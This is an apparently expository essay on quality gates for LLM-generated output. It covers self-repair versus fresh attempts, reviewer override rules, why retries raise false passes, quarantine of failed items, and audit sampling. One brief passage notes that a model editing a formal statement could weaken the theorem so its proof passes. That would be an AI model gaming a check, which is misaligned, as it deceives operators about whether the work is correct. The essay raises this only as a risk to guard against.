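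When a specification already runs, one way to get feedback on it is to ask the model to criticise its own work and rewrite it. After one round of this, the models had broken 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), and across all runs they broke more than they fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 79.7% of the planning problems right before reviewing its work and 70.3% afterwards. The critiques were also nearly useless as a gate, because on the logic problems the two Claude models in the study found fault with 100% of their wrong specifications but also with 90.6% of their correct ones.

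Vaccarino and colleagues' alternative, DRAGO, replaces the critique with fixed checks written in code. Some examine the specification alone, for example to see whether every name in it has been declared. Others rerun the solver to find which conditions contradict each other. A third group compares the specification with the problem text, for instance by checking whether it contains as many objects as the text mentions. The model still writes the correction, but bases it on a specific finding. If there is no serious finding, it changes nothing.

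DRAGO then keeps the rewrite only if it meets three conditions:

- It runs and still has the required names and structure.
- A rerun of the same checks gives a strictly lower total of serious findings.
- It has not achieved this by weakening the specification. In planning, for example, the rewrite may not contain fewer goals than before. A change that would alter the final answer may also need independent support, such as a second translation made from scratch.

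Otherwise the original stands. With this procedure, also limited to one round, the models broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications, or 1.3%. Average accuracy was 12.9 points higher than without repair and 8.7 points higher than with self-critique.

The findings raised accuracy more than the acceptance rule did. Adding the rule to self-critique raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, because the rule can reject bad rewrites but cannot produce good ones. But it was the rule that protected correct items. On the logic problems, DRAGO's checks raised a serious finding on 42.6% of the correct specifications, and the rule then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken them.

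An operator can copy the rule but would quarantine an item whose rewrite is rejected, because the original has already failed the gate. DRAGO has no quarantine, so it keeps the original as the final answer. The checks are harder to copy. Vaccarino and colleagues had to write a separate set for each formal language, and the checks still miss a specification that omits a condition but runs without errors. Customer replies have far fewer properties that code can test.

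Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a simple formula for whether such replacements help. Let e be the share of stopped items that are wrong, a the share of those that the repair fixes, and b the share of correct stopped items that it breaks. Then

net gain per stopped item = e·a − (1 − e)·b

and the attempt is worthwhile only if this exceeds its cost in the same units. Detecting errors well is not enough. A gate that stops every wrong item and nothing else has e = 1, but if the model replaces each error with another one, a = 0 and the operator has paid for nothing.

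In the running example, e is 64%. If one attempt fixes 34% of the wrong items and breaks 12% of the correct ones, it fixes 272 items and breaks 54 before the gate runs again. The gates written by GPT-6 Astra stop 946 wrong items and 2,934 correct ones, so the same attempt would fix 322 and break 352. If an acceptance rule lowered b from 12% to 1.3%, the attempt would break only 38. These rates come from different tasks and are only an illustration, but a gate with many false alarms needs a strict rule about which rewrites to keep.

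### When a reviewer may overrule the original

Some designs give the repair to a second model, which reviews the item and decides for itself whether to replace it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested how much damage this does and how much of that damage requiring evidence prevents. In each task, a proposal named one of seven policies. The right choice was the policy with the lowest total cost for everyone among those that respected a limit protecting one group. A reviewing model saw the task and the proposal and recommended a policy.

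Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under broad override, every recommendation took effect. Under the evidence rule, a recommendation took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed, with figures that code could check, that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't.

With broad override, the reviewers Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Under the evidence rule, both left all 96 unchanged and successfully repaired no fewer of the proposals that broke the limit.

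The evidence rule also never lets the reviewer improve a proposal that respected the limit but was not the best available. This hardly mattered in the policy tasks, because with broad override Qwen found the best policy in only 2 of 96 such cases and Mistral in 6. The reviewers did much better in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget. In those tasks the rule prevented 49 improvements out of 96 when Qwen was the reviewer and 84 out of 96 when Mistral was, while it protected 57 correct proposals with Qwen and 39 with Mistral.

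Which rule is better therefore depends on how many proposals are already right. With Qwen as reviewer, the evidence rule did better on project proposals that broke no limit if more than 46% of them were already the best choice. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%. In the policy tasks, the thresholds were 2% and 7%. An operator who uses the evidence rule will miss some improvements, such as better wording for a clumsy but accurate customer reply. That seems better than having accurate replies rewritten into wrong ones, at least while nobody reads most of the output.

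The reviewers may have replaced so many proposals because the form asked them for a recommendation, so Ali repeated the test on 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit and improved none of the second-best ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. It found the best policy in 30 of the 48 second-best cases but introduced 5 new violations. Neither model ever escalated.

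So an instruction such as "leave the item alone if it is correct" may work with one model and fail completely with another, while code that rejects a replacement without valid evidence works the same way with both. Both reviewers were small models and the tasks used artificial tables, so the rates are weak evidence about current frontier models. An operator can measure the rates for the model in use by sending some items known to be correct through the repair step and counting how many come back wrong.

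### Repairing or generating afresh

The operator can discard the failed item instead of showing it to the model, and have the model start again from the task. The new attempt doesn't build on the approach that failed, but it also can't make use of the gate's finding.

Arimbur compared repair with fresh attempts for four models on HumanEval, with five attempts in all. Repair had a higher pass rate for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), the same rate for Qwen3 32B, and a lower one for the smallest model (76.8% against 79.9%). Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fresh attempts used a setting that makes output more random.

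Vaccarino and colleagues found a larger advantage for repair. They generated three specifications for each problem and used an automatic rule to select one. This reached 80.0% on logic problems and 44.1% on constraint problems, compared with 88.8% and 59.9% for DRAGO. Even perfect selection would have reached only 81.3% and 46.0%. The models tended to repeat their mistakes. In one set of 500 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three attempts gave different answers on only 7.

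Repairing an answer seems to lose its advantage over starting again when the model isn't told specifically what is wrong. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, the model either started again from scratch or received its previous answer with a note that it was wrong. With an average of three attempts per problem, the larger of two Llama models solved 97.4% of the problems from scratch and 97.6% with the note. The smaller one solved 99.0% from scratch and 98.3% with the note.

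A gate that can name the fault should therefore send the item for repair, while one that reports only pass or fail might as well request a new item. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) combines the two approaches by estimating when further debugging stops helping a given model, then clearing the conversation and starting again from the problem statement. The idea is that a model with a long record of failed fixes keeps patching an approach it should abandon.

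### Why more attempts let more errors through

Even if one repair attempt fixes a third of the failures, extra attempts produce false passes as well as repairs. Arimbur recommends two attempts because they bring 76% to 95% of the gain from four, but that gain is measured with the gate itself, so it includes any false passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out the problem for fresh attempts. At the time, there was some hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its answer passed a check. Suppose that on each try the model gives a correct answer that passes with probability c, and a wrong answer that passes with probability w. If it keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability

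c / (c + w)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts raise the chance that some output passes, but they cannot raise the chance that a passing output is correct.

The problem gets worse when items differ in difficulty, as they nearly always do. Easy items pass early with correct answers, which leaves the hard ones in the queue, and each new try gives those another chance to pass with a wrong answer. In an invented batch of 1,000 stopped items, each try has a 60% chance of being right for half the items and a 5% chance for the other half. The gate stops 80% of wrong answers and, for simplicity, no correct ones.

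| Attempt | Items tried | Pass and are right | Pass and are wrong | Wrong share of those passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 325 | 135 | 29% |
| 2 | 540 | 115 | 85 | 43% |
| 3 | 340 | 45 | 59 | 57% |
| 4 | 236 | 21 | 43 | 67% |

The gate is equally good in every row, but from the third attempt on it releases more wrong items than correct ones because almost everything still in the queue is hard. In Arimbur's study, repair rates fell from 34% in the first round to 4% in the fourth, as one would expect if easier items were repaired first there too and hard ones remained.

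Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by using HumanEval's ordinary tests as the gate and a much larger hidden set to judge correctness. Weaker models produced more false passes, and even with unlimited tries, some could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One function that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

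Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct release a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty, and looked for the best number of tries. When the penalty was 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. False passes accumulated much faster for Llama 3.1 70B than for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their experiments covered only short programs with tests written by people.

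Meir and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many items. Their method, Reset and Discard, gives each item one attempt, removes it if it passes, and otherwise sends it to the back of the queue. They prove that this yields the most correct accepted items for any number of attempts, as long as the gate stops wrong items more often than correct ones. The proof relies on the same sorting, because an item that has failed is more likely to be a hard one, so another attempt on it is less likely to produce a correct item than a first attempt on a new one.

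Meir and colleagues also simulated imperfect gates on the mathematics problems, using the smaller Llama model. With a perfect gate, the model eventually answered 99.0% of the problems correctly. With a gate that passed 8% of wrong answers, the figure levelled off at 94.4%, and with one that passed 25%, at 90.3%. More attempts could not raise those two figures, because a problem was not retried once a wrong answer had passed.

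The proof supports giving every stopped item one attempt before any item gets two. It doesn't show that a second round is a good idea, because it counts correct releases and subtracts nothing for false passes. It also assumes fresh, independent attempts, whereas a repair attempt uses the gate's finding. The finding should raise c, but it may also raise w because it reveals to the model what the gate checks.

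The case for stopping after one repair attempt is that the first attempt brings most of the benefit, while later ones work on a worse mix of items with the same gate. The best number of attempts for a particular design depends on the gate's error rates and on how much harm a false pass does compared with leaving an item in quarantine.

An operator who wants a second attempt can reduce the risk by keeping one check out of the feedback. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) divides its tests this way in an experiment that compares one fresh attempt with one repair. The model receives the results of public tests, and hidden tests determine whether the selected answer is correct. In production, the hidden check could be a lookup whose findings never reach the repair model. That check would be less likely to pass a rewrite that only satisfies the first gate.

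### Where more attempts are safe

If a gate never passes a wrong item, w is zero and c / (c + w) equals 1 however small c is. A proof checker comes close to this. If a model submits a thousand failed proofs of a theorem and the next one passes, that proof establishes the formal statement as well as if it had been the first. False alarms matter little, because the model can try again and each retry uses only computing time.

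This holds only while the statement stays fixed. If the model may also edit the formal statement during a repair attempt, it can get its proof accepted by weakening the theorem, and the checker cannot detect this. The operator should lock the statement before the first attempt and compare it with the original after the last.

The same reasoning applies to pure format faults. A program that reads the file format can tell for certain whether a file is well formed, so repeated attempts will not let more badly formed files through. If ordinary code also confirms that the content has not changed, they will not add factual errors either. The exam-question pipeline allows up to three retries before it discards a question. For format faults, that limit only controls cost, but for content faults, each retry gives a faulty question another chance to pass the check.

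Even with a perfect gate, spreading attempts across tasks is more efficient than repeatedly retrying one. Meir and colleagues reanalysed 250 recorded runs of a coding agent on each of 266 real software faults, treating the project's own tests as the standard of correctness. Working on each fault until it was solved took 17 to 36 times as many runs as trying every fault once before returning to the failures, for the same number of solved faults.

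## Quarantine: holding failed items and choosing which to read first

An item that fails the gate again after its repair attempt goes into quarantine.

### States and permitted moves

A held item can leave quarantine in three ways.

| Move | Who or what makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Held to released by the operator | The operator, after reading the item | If the operator edits the item, the gates run again and the operator decides on anything they find |
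| Held to dropped | The operator, for one item or a whole kind of item | The record gives the reason |
| Held to expired | The clock | The item stays out of use for good |

An operator who wants a fresh attempt drops the held item and has the model generate a new one, which gets its own number and starts at the first gate.

Manufacturers have worked with similar rules for decades. Clause 8.7 of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, covers products that fail their requirements. Standards Malaysia's *Quality management systems* (2015), which adopts the 2015 edition unchanged, lists four ways to deal with such a product. The company can correct it, keep it apart or stop supplying it, inform the customer, or get authorisation to accept it as it is (a concession). It must check a corrected product again. A new edition replaced that text this year but keeps its core framework,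 according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI.

The standard's main contribution here is segregation, which is easy to get wrong in software. If held and released items share a database table and differ only in one column, a publishing query that ignores that column will publish them all. It is safer for the publishing code to accept only items marked for release, so that unmarked items stay unpublished. US drug manufacturers must work this way. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires them to label each lot of ingredients as quarantined, approved or rejected, and to withhold it from use until the quality control unit releases it. They do this with every lot, suspect or not, whereas the design here holds only items that a gate has stopped.

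Clause 8.7 also requires a record of the fault, the action taken, any concession and who decided. For a held item, that means both versions of the text, the gate's findings on each and the operator's decision. Recording the versions of the model, prompt, gate and reference data is also worthwhile, because items with the same fault often share one of these. The record should also list the item's deadline, the items that depend on it and how many minutes the operator spent reading it.

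An operator who releases an item unchanged should note whether the gate was wrong or the item has a minor fault. If the gate was wrong, the item is a false alarm and counts towards f. Releasing an item with a minor fault is a concession, and counting it as a false alarm would make the gate look worse than it is.

### Why time running out must never mean release

A held item has failed twice, so it is much more likely to be wrong than one that passed. Suppose three quarters of held items are wrong and 100 of them reach their deadline unread in a month. Releasing those 100 would send out about 75 wrong items. In the running example, 2.3% of the items that pass the gate are wrong, so 100 of those would include two or three wrong items.

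Release by default also lets more wrong items go out unread in months when the model does badly, because the quarantine fills up and the operator reaches a smaller share of it. The detection rate of the whole system therefore depends on how busy the operator is.

Withholding a correct item does harm too. The customer with the coat needs an answer before her 30 days are up. If a correct item is worth V and a wrong one does harm H, releasing an unread item that is wrong three times in four is worthwhile only if 0.25V is greater than 0.75H, meaning H is less than a third of V. A wrong return deadline surely does more harm than that. If the operator finds that one kind of held item is nearly always correct, they should change the gate for that kind and measure the result. When the customer's held reply expires, she should get a short fixed message saying that a full answer will take longer, with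 a link to the returns policy. The operator can write and check that message once.

Established software treats time running out in the same way. GitHub's *reviewing deployments* describes jobs that wait for a person's approval before they start, and that fail automatically if nobody approves them within 30 days. Programs also often pass work to each other as messages in a queue, and a message that repeatedly fails can go to a separate *dead-letter queue*, where a developer can look for the cause. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* describes a system where the developer chooses how many failures send a message there, and Amazon deletes the message when its retention period ends. Microsoft's *Overview of Service Bus dead-letter queues* describes a queue with no automatic clean-up, where messages stay until someone retrieves them. Neither system delivers a message just because time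 has passed.

Amazon's choice can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, while Microsoft's lets failed items accumulate indefinitely. An operator can avoid both problems by letting each item expire but keeping its record.

The retention limit on an AWS dead-letter queue can mislead, because in standard queues the period runs from when a message first entered the original queue. A message that spends one day there and then moves to a dead-letter queue with a four-day limit is deleted after three more days. For the reply to the customer, the clock should start when she asks her question, since holding the reply doesn't extend her deadline.

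Amazon recommends allowing enough attempts before a message goes to the dead-letter queue. That advice makes sense when each attempt processes the same message again, but not when each attempt rewrites the item.

### Items that depend on a held one

Some items depend on others. A code change may build on an earlier one, and an encyclopedia article may take a date from another article. AWS warns developers not to use a dead-letter queue where messages must stay in exact order. Its example is a set of editing instructions for a video, where changing the order of the edits changes the context of later ones.

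The system should therefore record what each item relies on and check before release that none of it is in quarantine. If something is, the dependent item waits, even though it has passed its own gates. What happens next depends on the held item:

- If the operator releases the held item unchanged, the dependent item can go out.
- If the operator edits it first, the dependent item goes through the gates again, because it may repeat what the operator has just corrected.
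- If the held item expires or the operator drops it, the system generates the dependent item again without it, or drops that too.

Items waiting on quarantined ones can easily outnumber them. Suppose the system holds 400 of 10,000 items, or 4%, and each of the others relies on five items. If faults are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the five is in quarantine is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. About 1,770 sound items would then wait for 400 doubtful ones, and longer chains of dependencies would make this worse. Having items draw on a checked table of facts instead of on each other helps. If someone discovers an error after release, the list of dependencies also shows which other items may contain it.

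### When the quarantine fills faster than the operator can read

If the system holds 400 items a month and the operator reads 300, the backlog grows by 100 a month. After a year it contains 1,200 items, which would take four months to read, and an operator who takes the oldest first is reading replies to customers who wrote three months ago. The operator also has no time for audit samples, so after a year they have checked none of the items the gate released.

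For that reason, the audit sample should come first and the quarantine should get what remains. If the operator sets aside 100 readings for the sample, 200 are left for the quarantine, which is 200 fewer than it needs.

How much this matters depends on how many held items are correct. A gate that misread a delivery time as a return period the first time will probably do so again, so false alarms tend to remain after the repair attempt. If a quarter of the 400 are correct, as assumed above, the operator releases 50 items unchanged for every 200 read. At six minutes per item, recovering each correct one takes 24 minutes of reading. If only 5% were correct, it would take two hours, and for a customer reply the operator would do better to write the answer by hand. Correct items also lose value while they wait.

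The next table compares five ways to remove the surplus of 200. All figures are illustrative. The last column counts wrong items released beyond those that already get through.

| Remedy | What happens each month | Correct items lost | Extra wrong items released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 200 held items run out of time unread | 50 | 0 |
| Dropping by kind | The operator drops 200 items of kinds that are correct only 10% of the time | 20 | 0 |
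| A less strict gate | 200 of the 400 pass unread | 0 | 150 |
| Less generation | Output falls from 10,000 items to 5,000 | About 4,500 | None, and existing errors halve |
| Fixing a common cause | The model generates 200 items again after one correction | 0, with 171 gained | 4 |

Because expiry needs no effort, the operator may never ask why the items failed. Software teams face the same problem with quarantined tests. In *Eradicating Non-Determinism in Tests*, Fowler (2011) advises teams to move tests that pass and fail at random out of the main set, so that people keep paying attention to the reliable ones. But quarantined tests can pile up and be forgotten, and the team then loses the protection they gave against faults without noticing. Fowler describes some teams that allow at most eight tests in quarantine and must clear them all when they reach the limit, and others that set a time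 limit, such as a week, for each test.

A limit on the number of items seems the more useful of the two for a lone operator. If the quarantine can hold only 200 items, the system can pause generation of whichever kind is filling it when it reaches that limit. The operator then has to deal with the cause before the system generates more of them.

Dropping a whole kind of item loses fewer correct ones than letting items expire, if the operator knows which kinds are usually wrong. The customer also learns at once that no automatic answer is coming, rather than at the deadline.

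Loosening the gate clears the backlog and releases more correct items, but it also releases 150 extra wrong ones if the gate picks the 200 no better than chance. A judge's score would probably do somewhat better than chance, but these items have already failed twice. For comparison, the first run of the gate misses only 200 wrong items in the entire month. Cutting all production in half is the most wasteful remedy, because it gives up thousands of good items to avoid 200 doubtful ones. Cutting only the product line that causes most of the failures may sacrifice very few good items.

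The last remedy is the best when it is available. Suppose the returns table has no entry for a new range of shoes, and the model has invented a return period in 200 replies. Reading ten of them would probably reveal this. The operator adds the entry, discards the 200 replies and has the model write them again. If the new replies have the usual p = 10%, s = 80% and f = 5%, the gate passes 175, of which 4 are wrong, and stops the other 25. The new entry also prevents the same fault next month.

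Clause 10.2 of ISO 9001 similarly requires a company that finds a fault to consider whether to remove its cause and, as part of this, to look for similar cases, according to Standards Malaysia. Message systems can return held items for processing in bulk. The command described in AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* returns messages oldest first, with new identifiers and a new retention period. An operator who copies this approach should link each returned item to its old record. Otherwise an item could keep failing and returning indefinitely, appearing new each time.

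Not every backlog has a common cause, and two items with the same finding may have failed for different reasons. The operator has to use the remaining readings on items that can't be fixed in bulk, so the order in which they read them matters.

### Finding the errors: which signal to trust

Two 2026 studies tested ways to choose what a reviewer reads. In both, answers reach users unless the reviewer catches them, which is the opposite of quarantine.

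In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small open models answer about 6,100 questions on company filings, each requiring a calculation. To measure a model's confidence, Wang had it answer a question eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Wang did this for every wrong answer and a random sample of the correct ones, then weighted the sample to estimate shares of all answers. Of all Qwen3-8B's answers, 19% were confident and wrong, compared with 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

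Wang then ranked the answers by five signals and counted the errors a reviewer would find in the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30%:

- *Self-assessment* asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- *Combined output* is a classifier trained on the self-assessment and on three measures of how probable the model found its own words.
- An *internal probe* is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations while it writes the answer.
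- An *early probe* reads the activations just before the answer begins.
- *Two-stage* spends part of the budget on combined output and the rest on the internal probe.

| Model and errors counted | Self-assessment | Combined output | Early probe | Internal probe | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all errors, at 10 / 20 / 30% | 22 / 37 / 50% | 22 / 38 / 51% | 22 / 38 / 52% | 27 / 45 / 58% | 27 / 45 / 58% |
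| Qwen3-8B, confidently wrong, at 20% | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all errors, at 10 / 20 / 30% | 21 / 36 / 48% | 22 / 38 / 51% | 18 / 33 / 45% | 22 / 38 / 51% | 23 / 40 / 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confidently wrong, at 20% | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all errors, at 10 / 20 / 30% | 18 / 32 / 44% | 21 / 38 / 53% | 22 / 39 / 52% | 26 / 44 / 58% | 26 / 45 / 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B, confidently wrong, at 20% | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% | 34% |

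A reviewer who picks 20% of the answers at random finds about 20% of the errors of any kind. Choosing answers by any of the signals found more errors overall. But on confident errors, the two output signals did little better than chance for Qwen and Gemma and much worse than chance for Llama, because they prioritize answers the model was unsure about. An operator who reads only doubtful-looking items may therefore find fewer confident errors than one who picks items at random.

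The probes did better, but few operators can use one. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally give. It also has to be trained for each task, since a probe trained on one set of financial questions lost much of its accuracy on another. Wang could not show that the probe did better on that second set, partly because there were few errors to find. All three models are small by current standards, and Wang did not test a separate model that reads the answer, which many gates use.

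### Risk, repairability and harm

Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't settle what to read, because some errors take a minute to correct and others can't be corrected from the material at hand. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose this score:

review value = r · c · h / q

Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, h is the harm it would do if wrong, and q is the effort needed to review it. Both r and c range from 0 to 1.

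They tested the score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them correct. They made the 360 wrong ones by changing a number, reversing a direction, adding an unsupported statement, exaggerating the scope of a finding or drawing the wrong conclusion. Each type of error had a fixed c and h. A wrong number had c = 1 and h = 1, while a wrong conclusion had c = 0.2 and h = 3. Every answer took the same effort to review.

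The reviewer could read 20% of the answers, or 144. The results are averages over 32 runs, as shares of the wrong answers.

| Ranking | Left unread | Still exposed after repair | Exposure weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 | |
| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 | 0.549 |
| Risk, repairability and harm | 0.600 | 0.716 | 0.668 |
| Best possible on each of the first two measures | 0.600 | 0.600 | |

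With 144 readings and 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unread, so both rankings found almost as many errors as possible. But ranking by the full score selected about 102 errors that the reviewer could repair, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

This clearly demonstrates the principle but is weak evidence of how much an operator would gain. Under a fixed rule, wrong numbers always counted as repairable, and exaggerated scope and wrong conclusions never did. The ranking used c values set for the same error types, so it already included much of the information that determined its score. When Park and colleagues raised the assumed values by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 against 0.881 for risk alone).

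Despite the gain, the full score raised the exposure weighted by harm from 0.549 to 0.668 in one run, because it left 63% of wrong conclusions and every case of exaggerated scope unread, compared with only 7% of wrong numbers. In a smaller test of 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risk, the full score lowered this exposure from 0.688 to 0.643, so it does not always increase it.

A more basic problem is that the repair measure counts an answer as exposed when the reviewer finds an error but can't repair it, even though an operator could withhold that answer. If withholding is an option, the first column of results is the relevant one, and there the two rankings are practically tied. Risk alone would then be the better choice in the main test, because it left less serious harm unread.

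### Ordering the held items

Inside the quarantine, an unread item harms no user by being wrong. Reading it is worthwhile because the operator may be able to release it, so a high risk of error is no longer a reason to read it first. The score of Park and colleagues needs a corresponding change:

value of reading a held item = u · v / q

where u is the chance that the operator can release the item, either as it is or after a quick correction, v is what its release would be worth, and q is the reading time. An item that can't go out before its deadline has v = 0, and the operator should drop it. Items that wait for the held one add to v.

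In these three invented cases, one customer reply has a value of v = 1. The gate stopped the reply for mentioning a 14-day delivery time, which is nearly always a false alarm. With u = 0.9 and two minutes to read, it scores 0.45. A product record that 20 finished replies depend on has u = 0.5 and v = 20 and takes six minutes, so it scores 1.7. A long article with a disputed summary has u = 0.5 and v = 5 and takes half an hour, so it scores 0.08. The operator should read the record first and the reply second, although ranking by risk would have put the reply last, and may never reach the article.

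The operator can estimate u from past decisions by counting how often items with a given finding turned out to be releasable. But if the ranking never brings up certain kinds of item, bad estimates for them are never corrected, and a gate could stop good articles for months without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore pick some held items at random to read. Twenty a month would be enough, though one month's sample gives only a rough estimate. If 5 of the 20 are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct items in the whole quarantine runs from about 9% to 49%. After three months at the same rate, it narrows to between 15% and 38%.

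## Sampling released items: what a small check can show

Reading held items at random shows how many of them are correct, and therefore false alarms. It can't show how many false passes there were, because the wrong items that the gate let through have already gone to users.

### What stopped items cannot show

A Columbia University audit of scientific references has the same gap. Researchers ran an automated checker over 21.6 million references in 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers (Business News This Week, 2026). The checker flagged 1,135 references as fabricated because it could not find the cited titles in online databases. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

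About 160 of the 1,135 flags were therefore probably false alarms, very few among 21.6 million references. But the experts reviewed none of the references that the checker passed, so their review can't show how many fabrications it missed. If one in 100,000 of those references is fabricated, the checker missed 216. If one in 10,000 is, it missed 2,160, more than twice as many as it correctly flagged. A random sample of 400 passed references would probably contain no fabrications in either case, so distinguishing between these rates would require a very large sample.

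*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the team's earlier audit of medical papers, acknowledges this limit. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision, the share of its flags that were justified, at 91%. The letter notes that this design "estimates precision but not recall", where recall is the detection rate, s. The system also ran its flags through several filters to remove false alarms, and each filter may have discarded some real fabrications. The share of medical papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. This trend is more reliable than the rates themselves, because a checker that missed a constant share of fabrications would show the same rise.

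Medical researchers call the underlying problem *verification bias*. Suppose doctors do a biopsy on most patients whose scan looks suspicious and send nearly everyone else home. Few of the ill patients with a clear scan get a diagnosis, so the scan seems to find almost every case. A correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 uses the verified patients to estimate what share are ill, separately for positive and negative results, then applies each share to everyone with that result. This works only if doctors verify some of the negative results, and if their choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result and other recorded facts.

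The same correction works for a gate. In the running example, the gate stops 1,250 items and passes 8,750. Suppose the operator reads 100 from each group, using the versions of the stopped items from before the repair attempt.

| Group | Items | Read | Wrong among those read | Estimated wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1,250 | 100 | 64 | 800 |
| Passed | 8,750 | 100 | 2 | 175 |

The gate stopped 64 of the 66 wrong items the operator has seen, which suggests a detection rate of 97%. Scaling the counts up to the full groups gives an estimate of 800 out of 975, or 82%, close to the true 80%. This estimate is still rough because it depends on two wrong items among 100. Even if the 800 were exact, s could be anywhere from about 56% to 97%.

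Lawyers use an *elusion test* to check for missed documents. In a big lawsuit, a company may have to search a huge collection of documents for relevant ones, and software discards most of the collection before any lawyer reads it. The test takes a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. An audit sample of released items works the same way, by counting the faulty items the gate let through.

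A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the software selects 10,000 documents, half of them relevant. Only about 0.5% of the discarded documents are relevant, yet the search has missed half of the relevant documents. A low release error rate can likewise come from a good model and a poor gate. This doesn't matter to users, but it matters to an operator deciding whether the gate catches enough errors to justify its false alarms.

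### Estimating the release error rate

Suppose, as in the quarantine example, that the system holds 400 items and releases 9,600, and the operator can read 100 of the released items for the audit sample. A program should pick the 100 at random from the full list of released items. If the operator picks short items, or ones that look doubtful, the result describes only items of that kind. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends random sampling for the same reason. Error-detection software helps find mistakes, but the share of wrong items among those it picks is a biased estimate of the overall error rate.

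If 2 of the 100 sampled items are wrong, the best estimate of the release error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. The interval is the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. At its upper end, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer wrong items only 2.5% of the time. At its lower end, a sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

| Items read | Wrong items found | 95% confidence interval | Wrong items among 9,600 released |
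|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 20 to 680 |
| 300 | 7 | 0.9% to 4.7% | 90 to 460 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 1.5% to 3.4% | 140 to 330 |

One month's sample can therefore rule out a very high error rate, but it can't distinguish a good month from a mediocre one. Combining three months' samples gives the interval in the second row, which applies to the average error rate over those months. All these intervals are valid only if the operator recognises every wrong item they read.

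Klie and colleagues studied data annotation, in which people label examples for training AI models and an expert rechecks some of the labels. For a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, they found that a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 about 2.75 points. They call such estimates too imprecise to be useful, but that seems too harsh for an operator who would otherwise have no estimate.

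They also advise against the formula in many textbooks, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 2 wrong items in 100, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, which starts at an impossible value and ends too low. If the sample contains no wrong items, it gives exactly zero, with no margin of error.

A sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the release error rate. If a share r of released items is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 items with no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the release error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 95 wrong items among 9,600. After 100 items with no errors, the limit is about 3%.

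The number of items the operator reads matters far more than their share of the output. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* describes factories that inspected a fixed percentage of each batch, mistakenly believing that this gave constant protection. If a factory checks 10% of each batch and allows no errors in the sample, a batch with 4% wrong passes 81% of the time if it contains 50 pieces but less than 2% of the time if it contains 1,000, because the sample grows from 5 pieces to 100. A sample of 100 items is about as informative for 9,600 released items as for 96,000.

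### First-pass items and repaired items

Of the 9,600 released items, 8,750 passed the gate on the first try and 850 passed after a repair attempt. Repaired items are probably wrong more often, since they come from a harder group. A simple random sample of 100 would contain only about nine repaired items, too few to show much about them. The operator can instead sample each group separately, for example by drawing 60 first-pass items and 40 repaired ones.

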